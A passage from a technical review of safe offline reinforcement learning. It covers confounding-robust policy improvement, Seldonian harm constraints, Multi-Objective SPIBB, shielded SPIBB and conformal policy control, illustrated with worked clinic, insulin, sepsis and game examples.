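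Copying the clinicians isn't safe here either. A program that has only the log can give B to a random 20% of patients, but it can't identify the severe ones, so its recovery rate would be 79.6%, nearly two points below the clinicians'. Falling back on the baseline is therefore safe only if the clinicians keep making the decisions. SPIBB, which mixes copied probabilities with new choices, can't fall back on the clinicians once its policy replaces them.

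The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that it protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. The observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, showed 40–50% less heart disease among women who took hormones. But its randomized trial stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had increased. Prescriptions then fell by 80%. One explanation is that the women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better, which the records didn't show.

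### How much hidden information to allow for

Nobody can measure unobserved confounding from the log alone, so Kallus and Zhou ask the user to set a limit on it, Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of getting the treatment) / (odds estimated from the log) ≤ Γ

The true odds can depend on how the patient would do on the treatment, which accounts for anything relevant the clinician noticed. If Γ is 1, the clinicians had no relevant information beyond the log. In the example, the odds of getting B in the log are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Among the 140 patients who would stay ill on B, 82 got it, so the odds are 82 to 58, or 1.41. Γ would have to be at least the ratio of these odds, about 5.7, to account for what the clinicians saw.

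Limiting the odds also limits the importance weights. If the weight computed from the log is W, the true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1). With Γ = 2, a patient on B whose computed weight is 5 could have a true weight anywhere from 3 to 9. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline. Petrik and colleagues' method does the same, but it looks for the worst case among plausible environments instead of among these weights.

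With Γ = 2, the lowest possible recovery rate for A in the example is about 83% and the highest possible for B is about 81%, so the algorithm still chooses "always A", which is wrong. The two ranges meet at a Γ of about 2.2, and from that value up the algorithm keeps the baseline.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough, the new policy is no worse than the baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients. The theorem also requires every treatment to have some minimum probability for every kind of patient. The error term is large, as in the other proofs. With the example's 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, one part of it alone is about 2.4, even though no policy could lower the recovery rate by more than 1. Reducing that part to 0.1 would require about 570,000 patients.

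The baseline here must be a rule that uses only recorded information, such as "treat nobody" or a written guideline. In the example, it could be "give B to a random 20%", which cures 79.6%, but not the clinicians' real policy, which cures 81.4%. A policy can therefore satisfy the theorem and still do worse than the clinicians. To guard against this, a user could require the new policy's worst-case recovery rate to exceed the clinicians' recorded rate, which can be calculated without weights. In the example, "always A" fails this check once Γ reaches about 2.7.

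Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating those policies on 13,594 women in the randomized trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, representing the therapy's other benefits. With a moderate bonus, the robust method did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ, while methods that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust method avoided harm with a small bonus by treating almost nobody, but with a large bonus it treated too few women and did worse than a method that ignored confounding.

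These results depend on Γ, and we can't determine the right value from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out one recorded variable at a time and seeing how much the estimated odds change. In the hormone data, the odds changed by a factor of at most about 1.2, except for strong predictors such as age. Someone who believes no hidden factor matters as much as age could therefore set Γ near 1.2. This is reasonable if the log includes most of what doctors consider, but in the clinic example it omits the main factor they consider.

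Later research has improved the calculations more than the choice of Γ. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit on the odds to long sequences of decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) criticizes Kallus and Zhou's method for lacking explicit formulas for its bounds and for not estimating them as precisely as the data allow. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also derives explicit formulas, and in one application its recommendation stayed the same for values of Γ from 1.5 to 4. It still calls the choice of Γ an important unresolved issue.

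### People who never vary

Some decision-makers always choose the same action in a given situation, so their logs contain no outcomes for the alternative. If a doctor gives B to every patient aged 60 or over and A to everyone younger, the log has no 59-year-old on B, and neither importance weights nor counts can be used to estimate how such a patient would do.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) fills the gap by assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes can change between similar cases. Suppose that 80% of the doctor's 60-year-olds recover on B, and that 70% of younger patients recover on A, whatever their age. If recovery on B changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, at least 75% of 55-year-olds would recover on it, and the doctor could safely give B to everyone over 50. If the limit is two points per year, the doctor could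 safely give B only to those over 55. The doctor can't tell from the log which limit is correct for younger patients, because no one under 60 received B.

The method considers each policy's worst case among all outcomes that fit both the log and the assumption, then chooses the policy whose worst case is best. The old policy's performance is known from the data, so the method can fall back on that policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the new policy is never worse than the old one if the assumption is true. With finite data, the guarantee allows the new policy to be worse by a limited amount. For the 1,891 cases in their application and δ = 0.05, that amount is more than half the largest possible utility, even before adding a term for the number of policies under consideration.

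The application was the Public Safety Assessment, a points system used to advise judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. One part flags arrestees with four or more points as a risk for violent crime. In a field experiment with one judge, the judge saw the assessment only in randomly selected cases. The flagging rule never varied, so two people with the same points always got the same flag.

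Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned each flag a harm of 1, to represent possible detention, and tried different values for the harm of a violent crime. If a crime was less than 11 times as harmful as a flag, their method raised the threshold from four points to six at a confidence level of 80%, which would remove 95% of the flags. If a crime was more harmful than that, the method kept the old threshold. The result also depends on the limit they assumed for how much the flag's effect could change from one score to the next. They used a rule of thumb to set this limit at three times the largest change in their estimates.

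The improvement disappeared when they moved the cost from the flag to the judge's decision to require cash bail. They then searched for better weights for the points system and found no change that was safe at any confidence level above zero, because the assessment had little effect on either the judge's decisions or the arrestees' behavior. They also found no safe change to the system's bail recommendations. The evidence for an improved rule therefore depends on treating a flag as costly in itself, regardless of what the judge decides.

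The baseline in this study was a published formula. Applying the method to the judge would require knowing the judge's own rule just as exactly, along with all the information it uses.

### When nobody recorded a reward

A driving log may record every turn of the wheel but include no score for the trip. Even so, people can often say which of two trips was better. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses such comparisons to get a lower bound on a policy's performance.

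Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a neural network to summarize each moment of a recorded run as a list of numbers, or features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns of two runs under some set of weights, the method assumes that a person prefers the second run with probability

e^(βR₂) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂))

where β reflects how reliable the person's judgments are. The method then draws many sets of weights, favoring those that make the actual comparisons likely, and computes the new policy's return under each. The value that 95% of these returns exceed is the lower bound. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop.

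The 95% here is a Bayesian probability over possible reward functions, so it depends on the features and on the model of how people compare runs.

Brown and colleagues tested the bounds on Atari games, hiding the score from the algorithm and giving it 12 ranked runs by mediocre players. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for a very long time and had the highest average return under the inferred rewards, at 102.5 compared with 57.6 for the best real player, although its true score was zero. The lower bound correctly ranked this policy below that player, at −1,557 compared with 31.5.

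The results for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, were less clear. The last column shows the bounds after the researchers added one run from each of the bottom two policies to the rankings.

| Policy | True score | Average inferred return | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained player | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strongest of the four trained players | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
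| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Optimized for the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

At first, the lower bound ranked the policy that never released the ball above a real player and ranked the best policy last. The best run in the original rankings had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little information about play at a much higher level. Two more comparisons corrected the order. The method also correctly ranked four human runs of Beam Rider, including one by a person who only pretended to play.

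Two obstacles remain before such a bound could support a guarantee over a human baseline. Brown and colleagues measured each policy's features by running it in the game, which offline methods are meant to avoid. Estimating those features from a log would require importance weights or a model of the environment. The inferred returns also have an arbitrary scale, so a user can't compare the bound with a fixed floor such as a 77% recovery rate. But the user could subtract the human's return from the new policy's under each set of reward weights, and accept the policy only if the difference is positive for at least 95% of the sets.

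## No more harm than the baseline: adding recorded harms as constraints

A test on return covers only what the reward measures. With 4,000 patients in the usual proportions, "always B" passes the clinic's recovery test, although its estimated bleeding rate is 2%, compared with the clinicians' 1.2%. The log records 48 bleeds (32 among the 3,200 patients on A and 16 among the 800 on B), but the test does not use them.

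### Testing for bleeding

The clinic can test for bleeding the way it tests for recovery. Let H be 1 for a patient who bled and 0 otherwise, and average (w − 1)H over the log, where w is the importance weight. A bleed on B contributes 4 and a bleed on A contributes −1, so the average is (16 × 4 − 32) / 4,000 = 0.008, a rise of 0.8 percentage points. The standard error is 0.0042, so the t-test's upper bound on the rise is 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.0042, or 0.015. The policy passes only if this bound is zero or less, so "always B" fails. A larger log wouldn't help, because it would only move the bound closer to 0.008.

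The new policy passes the safety test only if there is enough evidence that it does not increase harm. In the original log of 1,000 patients, harm rises by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant increase. The policy still fails the safety test, because the upper bound on the rise is 2.2 points.

The test is strict enough that a policy that causes exactly as many bleeds as the clinicians do will pass only about one time in twenty. For a policy to pass reliably, it has to cause noticeably less harm than the baseline, or the user has to allow a small increase in harm, such as 0.2 points.

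### Improving on both counts

Suppose the clinic treats all patients alike and gives B to a share p of them. Then

recovery rate = 0.75 + 0.10p

bleeding rate = 0.01 + 0.01p

The cure and bleeding rates both rise with p, so any p above the clinicians' 0.2 causes more bleeding and any p below it cures fewer patients. The clinicians' mixture is therefore the only one that is no worse on either count, and no amount of data will produce an improvement.

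To do better, the clinic needs to know which patients benefit from B and which bleed on it. Suppose that the log of 4,000 also records which patients have had a stomach ulcer, and that each drug's recovery rate is the same for patients with and without that history.

| | Bled on A | Bled on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with a past ulcer | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |
| 3,000 patients without | 12 of 2,400 (0.5%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) |

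The totals are the same as before, but all the extra bleeding on B now comes from patients with a past ulcer. If the clinic gives those patients A and everyone else B, recovery rises from 77% to 82.5% and bleeding falls from 1.2% to 1.0%.

Proving this is harder. The policy passes the recovery test, where the lower bound on its gain is 1.4 points. It fails the bleeding test because, although bleeding is estimated to fall by 0.2 points, the upper bound is a rise of 0.15 points. Passing would take about 12,600 patients. Bleeds are uncommon, and much rarer harms can be practically impossible to test. The clinic would also have to choose the grouping before seeing the test data, to avoid the multiple comparisons problem.

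### The Seldonian formulation

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a general framework. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, if it limits the probability of returning a solution with an undesirable property that the user has defined. For policies, the algorithm tries to maximize expected return, and for every harm i it must satisfy

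Pr( gᵢ(π_new) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

gᵢ(π_new) = (expected harm i under the new policy) − (expected harm i under the baseline)

Each harm has its own measure and its own δ. A clinic could allow a 1% risk of returning a policy that increases bleeding and a 10% risk of returning one that increases rashes. If the algorithm can't find a policy that passes every test, it returns No Solution Found.

The older methods that guarantee a policy's return are a special case of this framework, in which the only undesirable behavior is a lower return. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues point out that guaranteeing the return is not enough when the harm doesn't correspond to the reward, as in the clinic.

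The user only has to recognize a bad outcome in the record and give it a harm of 1, without knowing which policies are harmful. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page by the same research group, describes a medical researcher who marks blood sugar recordings that fall below a danger threshold. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint for agents that work in a team, where the harm measure could count collisions.

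When harm is compared with the baseline, the user doesn't have to name an acceptable rate of bleeding. But the new policy is then allowed to cause as much harm as the clinicians do, however much that is. A user who wants less harm can set a fixed limit instead, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* mentions in a footnote.

No Solution Found can have very different causes. "Always B" fails the bleeding test because it causes more bleeding, while the policy based on past ulcers fails because the log is too small. The clinic should give up on the first policy and collect more data for the second, but the output is the same for both. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues say that explaining this output to the user is an open problem.

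### What extra constraints cost

With several harms to test, dividing δ among them seems natural. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) does this in a version of its method that uses importance sampling. With d objectives, each bound has at most a δ/d chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ.

For a single candidate policy, the guarantee doesn't require dividing δ among the harms. A policy that increases bleeding has at most a 5% chance of passing the bleeding test, which it must pass before the algorithm can return it. Adding other tests can only lower its chance of being returned. In the clinic, halving δ would raise the number of patients needed for the ulcer policy from about 12,600 to 17,800 without strengthening the guarantee on the returned policy. Dividing δ is useful if the clinic wants to rely on all the bounds together,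 for example to publish a minimum recovery rate and a maximum bleeding rate.

Dividing δ does matter when an algorithm tests several candidates on the same data. The importance-sampling version by Satija and colleagues tests ten mixtures of the old and new policies and returns the best one that passes. It doesn't divide δ among the ten, so its actual risk could be higher than δ.

The main drawback of extra constraints is that good policies fail more often. If a policy has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 51% chance of passing three tests and an 11% chance of passing ten. Each new constraint may also rule out policies that were acceptable before, as the bleeding constraint did for every mixture of A and B except the clinicians' own.

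### Insulin for a simulated patient

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tried their framework on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages health over time. Too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma and even death. The experiment used a simple formula for the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR

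The settings CF and CR differ from person to person, and a doctor has to estimate them. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate requires 6 units of insulin at a CR of 10 and about 7 at a CR of 8.5, plus any correction for current blood sugar.

The patient was one adult in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The adult ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times, and each day was one episode. The baseline was a doctor's first guess at the ranges, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the simulation drew a new pair of settings from these ranges every day. The ranges included nearly optimal settings, with CR around 10, and dangerous ones, with CR around 8.5. The algorithm could keep the doctor's ranges or switch to one of 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

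The reward penalized the squared distance from the target blood sugar at every minute of the day, twice as heavily below the target as above it. The harm measure used only the below-target part of this penalty. With only 27 candidates, the algorithm didn't need to split its data. It tested them all on the whole log and divided the δ of 0.05 by 28, one share for each candidate and one for the baseline. It then chose the passing candidate with the highest estimated return. Because the bounds came from t-tests, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian".

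For comparison, they ran a method that used the same estimates but had no safety test. It chose the candidate with the highest estimated return. They ran both methods 200 times for each amount of data, from five days to a year.

The comparison method often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar heavily. Its failure rate fell to about 5% only after about 75 days of data. The constrained algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement after one month and always did after about five. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could be up to about 1.5%, which is well below the permitted 5%.

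The guarantee required little extra data here, since the constrained algorithm began returning new settings frequently at around 75 days, just as the comparison method became reasonably safe. In the earlier version of the experiment in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the constrained algorithm took 100 to 150 days to reach that point.

This is good evidence that a penalty in the reward doesn't prevent harm when data are scarce. A policy that looks good by luck, like "always C" in the clinic, may do badly on everything the reward includes. The result is weaker evidence for testing harm separately from return. For this patient, every available change that improved the return also increased high blood sugar, so the improvement must have come from reducing low blood sugar. A safety test on the return alone would therefore probably have prevented the same failures.

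A second experiment separates the two better. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues kept the reward but changed the harm to the share of the day with high blood sugar. They checked all 27 candidates, and each one either increased this harm or lowered the return. The algorithm correctly returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. Even with a full year of data, the comparison method increased high blood sugar because doing so improved the return. As in the clinic without ulcer records, no available policy improved one measure without worsening the other.

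In the original experiment, where low blood sugar was the only constrained harm, the constrained algorithm also increased the time with high blood sugar. The constraint protects only against the harms the user lists, so the algorithm can make any other outcome worse while improving the return.

The algorithm needed more data when the researchers scored harm by counting only the minutes with blood sugar at or below 70 mg/dL, instead of weighting low values by their severity. They suggest that the severity measure gives more information because it is above zero much more often. Grading near misses, rather than counting only severe harms, will usually reduce the number of records a user needs.

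The problem was easier when the doctor's initial ranges were far off. The algorithm then found settings that reduced both low and high blood sugar, although only low blood sugar was constrained. In repeat experiments on all ten adults in the simulator, using several definitions of harm, the failure rate always stayed well below 5%.

The log in these simulated experiments was unusually favorable because the settings varied at random every day, with known probabilities, and no hidden information influenced them. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues present the study as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for use.

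### Multi-Objective SPIBB

The insulin algorithm could test every candidate policy because it had only 27. With hundreds of states and several actions in each, there are far too many policies to test. Satija and colleagues instead extend Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for departing from the baseline. The user chooses how much each objective counts toward the quantity being maximized, and the method adds a constraint that keeps every objective from doing worse than under the baseline. A harm is treated as an objective with negative rewards.

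The weighted sum can't do this alone, because a large gain on one objective can outweigh a loss on another. The added constraint uses the *advantage* Aₖ(s, a), which is how much better action a does on objective k than the baseline's average choice in state s. For every state and every objective, the new policy has to satisfy

Σₐ π(a|s) × Aₖ(s, a) ≥ 0

In the clinic without ulcer records, drug B has an advantage of +8 points on recovery and −0.8 points on bleeding, while drug A has −2 and +0.2. If a share p of patients get B, the recovery constraint is 8p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p must be at least 0.2. The bleeding constraint is 0.2(1 − p) − 0.8p ≥ 0, so p must be at most 0.2. Only p = 0.2 satisfies both constraints, so the method returns the clinicians' mixture.

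The ulcer records divide patients into two states, those with a past ulcer and those without. Among patients without a past ulcer, the drugs cause bleeding equally often, so the method can give all of them B if the budget allows. Among patients with a past ulcer, the two constraints conflict as before, so the method keeps the clinicians' mixture. Recovery rises to 83% and bleeding stays at 1.2%.

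This differs from the policy that gave A to every patient with a past ulcer, which lowers those patients' recovery rate from 77% to 75% and makes up for it among other patients. A Seldonian test on the averages allows this trade, but the advantage constraint forbids it because it applies to each state separately. The stricter rule protects patients with a past ulcer better, but it also excludes the only policy of the two that reduces bleeding.

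### The proposition and its slack

Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses at most

εV / (1 − γ)

on every objective, from every starting state. Here ε is the budget and V is the largest possible size of a return. Extra objectives hardly affect this. In a problem with 25 states, ten objectives would raise δ by less than a millionth of its value, because the error bound already has to allow for 2²⁵ sets of possible next states.

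The proof uses a theorem from Soft-SPIBB, and the advantage constraint ensures the condition that the original algorithm did not. But the advantages still come from an estimated model, so the proposition has the other gap that Scholl and colleagues found in the Soft-SPIBB proof.

Even if the proposition is correct, the slack is large. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Satija and colleagues use, a budget of 0.1 permits a loss of ten times V, but no policy can lose more than twice V.

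### One hundred random grids

Satija and colleagues measured how often the method fails in 100 randomly generated environments. Each was a 10 × 10 grid on which the learner had to reach the opposite corner, with a pit in about 30% of the squares. One reward favored reaching the goal quickly, and a second subtracted a point for every step spent in a pit. The baseline mixed the optimal policy with random moves, and the logs contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes. A run counted as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either reward. With δ = 0.1, at most 10% of runs should fail.

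A method that only maximized the weighted sum in the estimated model had a high failure rate at every log size. More data didn't help, because the weighted sum can rise even when one objective gets worse. Adding only the advantage constraint reduced failures when the log was large, but with small logs the estimated advantages were too unreliable. Multi-Objective SPIBB, which also limits departures from the baseline, kept the average failure rate below 10% at all log sizes. So did the version that uses importance sampling. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved more than the importance-sampling version with the same amount of data.

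The tuning required a simulator, as it did for SPIBB's threshold. The failure rate is also an average over many environments and baselines, so it could be higher than 10% in some of them.

In a smaller test on ten boards, the researchers added different kinds of pits, each with its own reward. Both methods could still find improvements with up to 17 objectives, but with more than that they mostly returned the baseline. The error bound barely changes with the number of objectives, so a likely reason is that few policies are at least as good as the baseline on so many objectives at once.

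### Sepsis treatment

Satija and colleagues also applied the method to the hospital records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. The researchers used 48 recorded variables to group the patients' conditions into 750 states, and they grouped the possible treatments into 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

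The second objective penalized rare treatments. A policy received a reward of −10 each time it chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times for that state in the training data. Earlier studies had found that policies trained on survival alone recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment, and the penalty was meant to prevent this.

The table gives the estimated scores. Higher is better for survival, and lower is better for rare treatments.

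| Policy | Survival | Rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Unconstrained, maximizing survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, maximizing survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Unconstrained, both objectives weighted equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, both weighted equally | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When survival was the only objective, the unconstrained method's score for rare treatments was twice the clinicians'. Multi-Objective SPIBB kept its score just below theirs but hardly improved survival. When survival and rare treatments were weighted equally, both methods appeared to do much better than the clinicians on both measures.

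The survival scores are implausibly high. They are off-policy estimates, since nobody treated a patient according to these policies. A score of 97.7 would mean that at most 1.2% of patients die, whereas 13.8% of the patients in the data died. Different doses of fluids and vasopressors are very unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths. Even a score of 86.8 would mean at least halving the number of deaths. Unobserved confounding may also bias the estimates.

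The recommendations are easier to interpret. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressor. The policy trained only on survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, and more than half of these recommendations were for a high dose. A policy from Multi-Objective SPIBB recommended a vasopressor in 93 of them, much closer to normal practice.

Most of the drop from 562 to 93 probably comes from including rarity in the objective rather than from the safety constraints. The policy with 93 recommendations weighted survival and rarity equally, and it scored the same as the method does with an unlimited budget for departing from the clinicians. The unconstrained method also scored almost the same once it used equal weights. The researchers set δ to 1 for Multi-Objective SPIBB in this study, so these results come with no stated confidence.

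Deleting the rare treatments from the data is a simpler way to avoid them, but it can remove useful evidence. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 records in a state, the unconstrained method's survival score fell to 11.3, below the clinicians' 66.0 in that comparison. Keeping those records and penalizing rarity as a separate objective gave a score of 86.8.

"Harm" in this study means only that a treatment was rare. This definition counts an unusual treatment as harmful even though it may be right for an unusual patient, and it misses any serious side effects of common treatments. Deaths were the only effect of treatment recorded in the log of rewards, so a policy could satisfy both constraints and still cause more injuries than the clinicians, as long as it used common doses.

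## Fixed limits on harm: shields and conformal calibration

A new policy that only matches the baseline on harm is still dangerous if the baseline is. Two methods from 2026 let the user set a limit on harm, such as a bleeding rate of 5%. Shielded SPIBB bans actions that could be too dangerous and applies the ban to the baseline too. Conformal policy control starts from a policy already within the limit and calculates how far a new policy may depart from that policy.

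### Banning actions that could be too dangerous

In reinforcement learning, a *shield* is a rule that removes dangerous actions from a policy's choices. Building one usually requires a known model of every part of the environment that matters for safety, but Galesloot and colleagues build theirs from the log.

The user lists the unsafe states (a bleed, say) and the target states (discharge from the clinic), and chooses θ (theta), the largest acceptable chance of failing to reach a target without passing through an unsafe state. The algorithm estimates the probability of every transition from the log and puts a margin on either side of it:

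margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of times the log records the action in that state, and δ_T is δ divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true probability lies within its margin.

The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode to find each action's worst case. Suppose a treatment leads to discharge for 70% of patients, complications for 20% and a bleed for 10%, each with a margin of ten percentage points, and that half the patients with complications go on to bleed. The estimated risk is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 20%. In the worst case, 20% bleed at once and another 20% have complications, so the risk is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 30%. With θ = 25%, the shield bans this treatment, although its estimated risk is within the limit.

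Each banned action's probability in the baseline is split equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then runs as usual, except that it copies this shielded baseline for rare actions and chooses only among allowed actions elsewhere.

In the clinic with 4,000 patients, the recorded bleeding rates are 1% on drug A and 2% on drug B. With δ = 0.05 and four possible transitions, the margins are 2.8 points for A and 5.6 points for B, so the worst cases are 3.8% and 7.6%. If θ is 5%, the shield bans B, so the shielded baseline gives everyone A. This lowers bleeding from 1.2% to 1.0% but lowers recovery from 77% to 75%. The improvement guarantee now compares the new policy with this shielded baseline, so it no longer protects the clinicians' recovery rate.

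Allowing B would take about 2,800 patients on that drug, or 14,000 in all. Much of this caution comes from the formula, which gives the same margin for a 2% risk as for a 50% risk. With the existing log, an exact binomial interval would put B's worst case at about 3.6%, which is low enough to allow B. Galesloot and colleagues chose the simpler formula and note that tighter ones may be possible.

### What the shield's theorem covers

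The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action leaves a true chance of at least 1 − θ of reaching a target safely. It has four conditions:

- The user has listed all the unsafe states and the targets.
- The user knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.
- Every state has at least one action that passes.
- The limit applies afresh in each state and ignores risks the policy has already taken.

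The second condition can fail without warning. If the user doesn't realize that a drug can cause a bleed and the log happens to contain no bleeds, the shield sets the probability of a bleed to exactly zero.

The third condition fails whenever the limit is too strict for the data. In the clinic, neither drug passes at θ = 2%. The algorithm then allows the action that comes closest to passing, plus any others within a small range of it. The user always gets a policy, but in states where no action passes, the policy is not guaranteed to meet the stated limit.

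The result's main weakness is that it ignores past risk. The theorem assumes that the policy takes the safest available actions from the next step on, but nothing requires it to. Suppose a patient has ten visits, and at each one the doctor can choose a slow treatment with no risk or a fast one with a 5% risk of a bleed. Using the fast treatment once and the slow one afterwards carries a 5% risk, so a shield with θ = 20% allows the fast treatment at every visit. A policy that maximizes return may well choose it all ten times, for a total risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Galesloot and colleagues call such a policy "θ-safe" because it uses only allowed actions, but θ doesn't limit its chance of causing harm over an episode. They ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

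### Four simulated problems

Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded SPIBB on four problems, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 runs of each experiment. They also shielded DUIPI, which penalizes actions with uncertain values. In every problem, unsafe states had a negative reward and safe states had a reward of zero or more.

| Problem | States | Unsafe states | θ | Shielded methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 50 | Five traps | 0.2 | Average return slightly below zero with small logs, but better than without a shield |
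| Boat near a waterfall | 26 | Going over the edge | 0.2 | Average return above zero |
| Frozen lake | 64 | Holes in the ice | 0.2 | Almost no policies with a negative return |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | Being caught by a ghost | 0.01 | Worst 1% of runs better than the unshielded average at every log size |

With small logs, the shielded methods had higher average returns than the unshielded ones, and the gain was generally larger in the worst 1% of runs. With large logs, both reached similar returns. The shield therefore did not stop the methods from finding nearly optimal policies in these problems, although in principle it can block an action with a high reward and a small risk.

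Some of the shield's advantage with small logs probably comes from information the user supplies. The frozen lake has roughly 770 possible transitions, so the estimates for an action recorded ten times have a margin of error of about 69 percentage points, which makes them almost useless to the shield. But if the map shows that a move can't end in a hole whichever way the player slips, the shield can allow that move without any data. Ordinary SPIBB isn't given the map or the list of holes.

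The experiments don't show whether θ held. Galesloot and colleagues judged safety by the return, since a negative return proves that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. But a policy that sometimes falls into holes can still have a positive return if it reaches the goal often enough. On the frozen lake with small logs, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

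The choice of θ also depends on the size of the log. Galesloot and colleagues picked values that worked well for small logs, where wide margins make the shield stricter than θ alone would make it. As the log grew, the margins narrowed, the shield allowed more actions, and in some problems the shielded baseline got worse.

### Diluting a new policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy whose expected loss is at most α, the user's limit, and a new policy that someone has optimized without regard to safety. Their method combines the two by capping how much the new policy may favor any action. For a case x, it makes the probability of action a proportional to

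min( π_new(a|x), β × π_safe(a|x) )

where β is the cap. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a very low cap, the result is the safe policy, and with a very high one, it is the new policy.

Suppose the clinicians' policy is the safe one, the new policy gives B to 90% of patients, and the loss is 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise.

| Cap β | Patients on B | True bleeding rate |
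|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 1.33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.67% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 1.9% |

At a cap of 0.5, B's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A's weight stays at 0.1, its value under the new policy, because that is below A's cap of 0.4. The weights are equal, so half the patients get each drug.

The clinic doesn't know the true bleeding rates, so it must choose the cap β from the safe policy's log. For each cap, the method estimates the loss by reweighting the old records and adding one imaginary patient with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. It starts with the lowest cap and raises it as long as the estimate stays at or below α. For α = 1.5%, a log of 1,000 patients in the usual proportions gives a cap of 0.25 and puts a third of patients on B. With 4,000 patients, the imaginary patient affects the estimate less, so the cap rises to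 0.40 and 45% get B.

To apply the cap, the method uses *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability

min( 1, β × π_safe(a|x) / π_new(a|x) )

and otherwise draws again. At a cap of 0.5, it always keeps A and keeps B 11% of the time, so it needs five draws per patient on average. This is wasteful for two drugs but useful for a language model, because nobody has to add up the probabilities of every possible text. The user can also change α later without retraining either policy. And since the cap applies to every action, it limits how much any harm missing from the log can increase.

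### Why a stricter setting can do more harm

The method builds on *conformal risk control*, which chooses a setting from past data so that the expected loss on the next case stays below α. Its proof requires *monotonicity*, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. A program that lists possible diagnoses meets this condition, because adding diagnoses to the list can't cause the right one to be missing.

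A program that deletes doubtful claims from a medical answer doesn't meet the condition that a stricter cutoff must never raise the loss, if the loss is the share of remaining claims that are false. Suppose an answer has four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the second is false. Keeping all four gives a loss of 25%. A stricter cutoff of 0.75 removes two true claims and raises the loss to 50%.

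Capping a policy raises a different difficulty, because the cap changes how many patients get B but not whether a patient given B bleeds. The expected loss can also go up and then down as the cap rises, for instance if the new policy slightly favors a dangerous drug and strongly favors a harmless one.

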